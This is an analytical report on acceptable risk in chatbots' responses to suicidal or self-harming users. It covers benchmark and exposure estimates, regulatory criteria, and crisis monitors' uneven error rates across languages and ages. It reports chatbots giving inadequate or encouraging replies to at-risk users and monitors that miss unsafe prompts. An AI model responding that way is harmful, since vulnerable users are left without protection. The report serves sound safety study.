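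Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, just as engineers often add a safety margin to their estimates. This advice doesn't suit tests that are deliberately harder than ordinary use, such as some of OpenAI's.

Yu and colleagues also gave an example about American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, and calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times as great as Claude Sonnet 5's. Reach alone would make it about 20 times as great, but the measure also includes how far the replies fell short, which implies that Claude's were somewhat worse on average.

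These figures are illustrations, not counts of harmed teenagers. The researchers had to assume how often teenagers talk to each chatbot, and they used a language model to grade the replies. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items (95% interval about 58% to 90%).

Mengesha and colleagues use public data to track risk over time, and estimate harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for harm to occur. They ask, for example, how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support.

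| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

In 2025, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose. When the number of conversations triples, the failure rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. Whether the year was an improvement depends on whether the limit on acceptable risk applies to the rate or the total.

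The totals in the table are probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took failure rates from OpenAI's test of challenging conversations and applied them to ordinary users of every major chatbot. The trend is more reliable because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. Even so, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell.

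### Criteria for acceptable risk

The simplest criterion is a fixed numerical ceiling. Outsiders can check it, and a company can't relax it when an improvement turns out to be expensive. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health and technology organisations, recommends several such limits for chatbots that give general health advice. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends that fewer than 0.01% of conversations be flagged as unsafe by automated systems or reviewers.

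For a service with a million conversations a day, that limit allows 100 flags a day. How strict it is depends on how many conversations involve suicide risk. If 1% do, as in the Ash audit, the chatbot would reach the limit by failing 1% of them. If only 0.05% do, it could fail one in five and still meet the limit.

A ceiling on flags also favors bad monitors. A monitor that never flags anything would meet the ceiling, while one with a specificity of 99.2% would flag 80 times the permitted share even if every conversation were safe. The ceiling should therefore apply to an estimate of the true rate, based on an audit large enough to support that estimate.

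A second approach is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. Unlike a ceiling, ALARP gives a company a reason to improve after it has reached an acceptable level, and the standard rises as better monitors become available. Under ALARP, ChatGPT should also do more than a service with 10,000 users. The weakness is that what counts as reasonable depends on costs, which the company usually knows better than anyone else and has an interest in overstating. A regulator could reduce this problem by combining ALARP with a ceiling on risk.

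Both criteria can ignore false alarms and the good a chatbot does. A full cost-benefit analysis includes them, using cost ratios like those for setting a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues say it should also subtract any harm AI prevents by displacing other causes of harm. But the result depends heavily on the share of flagged users who benefit, which nobody knows. Adding everything up also allows small benefits for millions of people to outweigh one person's death, which many people would reject.

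The result also depends on whose losses count. In an illustrative estimate for copyright violations, Yu and colleagues assumed that about one failure in 500 leads to a legal penalty. A company that considered only its own expected penalties would ignore the other 499. If lawsuits over missed suicide risk were similarly rare, such a company would spend far too little on its monitor.

Another option is to require that a product be no worse than some alternative. This avoids demanding perfection from a chatbot when people make mistakes too. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, made this argument to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee in November 2025. The minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2025), record a comparison with self-driving cars, which are judged against human performance.

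It is hard to choose what to compare the monitor with. Compared with the same chatbot without a monitor, almost any monitor that catches something will reduce the number of misses. Compared with a human moderator who recognises 95% of harmful conversations, the monitor with 59.4% sensitivity misses far more. But reading a million conversations a day, at three minutes each, would take 50,000 hours. If the company could afford to have moderators read only a random 1% of them, they would catch at most 1% of the harmful ones, far fewer than the monitor would.

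If the alternative is no chatbot at all, the acceptable risk depends on what users would do instead. Some would talk to a friend or a doctor, but others turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else. The therapy chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial, so having no chatbot isn't always safer. The trial didn't test whether a general chatbot helps more people than it harms.

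The strictest proposal is to release no chatbot until it has passed a stress test. Frances (2026), in *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, argues that companies should have stress-tested their chatbots before launch and must now test both new and existing models. Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, interviewed Monperrus and Stenqvist, two software specialists who are developing such a test. Their simulated patients have conditions such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts and talk to the chatbot for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. A chatbot might handle the first mention of suicide well but respond less safely as the user persists.

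Testing before release protects the people who would otherwise be the first to discover a fault, and long conversations can reveal failures that single prompts miss. But a stress test needs a pass mark, and Monperrus and Stenqvist acknowledge that there is no agreed benchmark for "safe enough". Their proposal therefore specifies when to test but not how much risk to accept. They had not yet checked their method with practising clinicians, and they hope to sell it to AI companies. If the new model is safer than the one people already use, delaying its release also leaves them exposed to more risk.

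### What laws and standards require

Only one of the main rules and standards sets numerical limits, and it is voluntary.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Who judges the risk | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | The manufacturer, under its own policy | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk AI systems | The provider, subject to official checks | No |
| FDA committee's advice | Generative AI devices for mental health | The FDA | No |
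| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Not specified | No |
| CHAI's recommendations | Health-advice chatbots | Whoever adopts them | Yes |

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to have a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, but leaves the criteria to them. A note in the standard, quoted by Outsourced Pharma (2020), lets the policy aim for risk as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as low as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, gives the example of a policy that forbids any risk of death, and warns that it could keep some devices off the market. The accompanying guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate, which may include a rare failure in a new chatbot.

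Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in certain medical devices. It probably doesn't cover the crisis monitors in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and control those they can't eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The clause doesn't specify who judges this, but the provider runs the risk-management process and so makes the first decision.

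These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The FDA's committee discussed only medical devices, not general chatbots. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. It wanted developers to report false-negative rates for safety events, but did not say what rate would be acceptable. Trials of a version that worked without a clinician might need to show that it did as well as one with human involvement, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory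 Committee* (2025).

How a company describes its product can affect whether a regulator gets to decide at all. At the same meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that wellness chatbots could remain low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

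California's SB 243 does cover consumer products. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), and a state office will publish the data. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation (California Legislature, *CA SB243*), but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

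The number of referrals doesn't show whether a monitor works. In the earlier example of a million messages, Verily's filter would produce about 8,500 referrals, mostly false alarms. If a company halved the false alarms without missing any more people at risk, referrals would fall to about 4,500, and the company might appear to be helping fewer people. A report that included the number of users and the results of a random audit would be much more useful.

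CHAI recommends that fewer than 1% of users report an adverse experience "during a defined timeframe", but doesn't say how long that should be. For ChatGPT, 1% would be 12 million people. CHAI also recommends that at least 90% of escalations succeed, and that F1, a score combining PPV and sensitivity, be at least 0.85. Verily's filter scores 0.99 on Verily's own test messages, half of which were crises. If only 0.05% of messages were crises, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.11. A company could therefore pass or fail with the same filter, depending on the share of crises in its test.

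In medicine, a body such as the UK National Screening Committee reviews the evidence before a screening programme starts. For most consumer chatbots, the company decides which risks to accept, and courts or regulators may examine the decision after something goes wrong.

### Who bears the errors

An acceptable average can hide an unacceptable risk for one group. Suppose 90% of at-risk users write in languages for which a monitor has 95% sensitivity, and the other 10% write in languages for which it has 56%. The overall sensitivity is 91%, but the smaller group accounts for about half of the misses. If the smaller group grows to 30% of at-risk users, overall sensitivity falls to 83%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

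Such a change in users is plausible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries.

The 56% comes from *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which tested several monitors on 665 prompts from Taiwan. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, or 43.6%. About 69% of the missed prompts used a style of gossipy question common on Taiwanese internet forums, which can make a hostile remark look like a request for information.

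Qwen3Guard was trained on far more Mandarin and missed fewer unsafe prompts, but in its strict mode it wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. Eighteen of those concerned politics, including a request for a neutral speech by Taiwan's president about the war in Ukraine. Most of its false alarms would therefore affect people who discuss politics.

Retraining Llama Guard on local examples reduced its misses to 6% and its false alarms from 2.6% to 0.2%. The test somewhat favours the retrained version, because its training and test prompts came from the same collection. Meta also doesn't list Mandarin among the original model's supported languages, and the unsafe prompts mostly involved topics such as hate and sexual content. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a monitor misses suicidal users in Taiwan, but they do show that a company can't assume its English error rates apply elsewhere.

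CHAI recommends that F1 scores differ by no more than 0.05 between groups, but this isn't enough to ensure equal protection. If a monitor has 95% sensitivity and a PPV of 77% for one group, and 77% sensitivity and a PPV of 95% for another, the F1 is 0.85 for both. But the monitor is more than four times as likely to miss an at-risk person in the second group. Companies should compare groups on sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately.

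A user's age affects both the risk and the consequences of an error. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers, but Mengesha and colleagues had to treat conversations alike regardless of age. A false alarm can also harm a teenager more than an adult, since it may alert a parent. The FDA committee wanted much stronger evidence for patients aged 21 and under, and thought developers should design devices separately for each age group. Some members also worried that disadvantaged young people would get chatbots while others got clinicians.

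To find the few users at risk, a monitor has to process everyone's conversations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may end up keeping sensitive mental-health information. Users who are never in danger lose some privacy and get no direct benefit from the monitor.

Measuring a monitor's errors by group requires enough cases in each group. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of at-risk users in each of ten languages, a company would need about 60 confirmed cases per language with no misses, or 600 in all. Finding 60 cases could take years in a language that few users write in, and the monitor may work worst in those languages.
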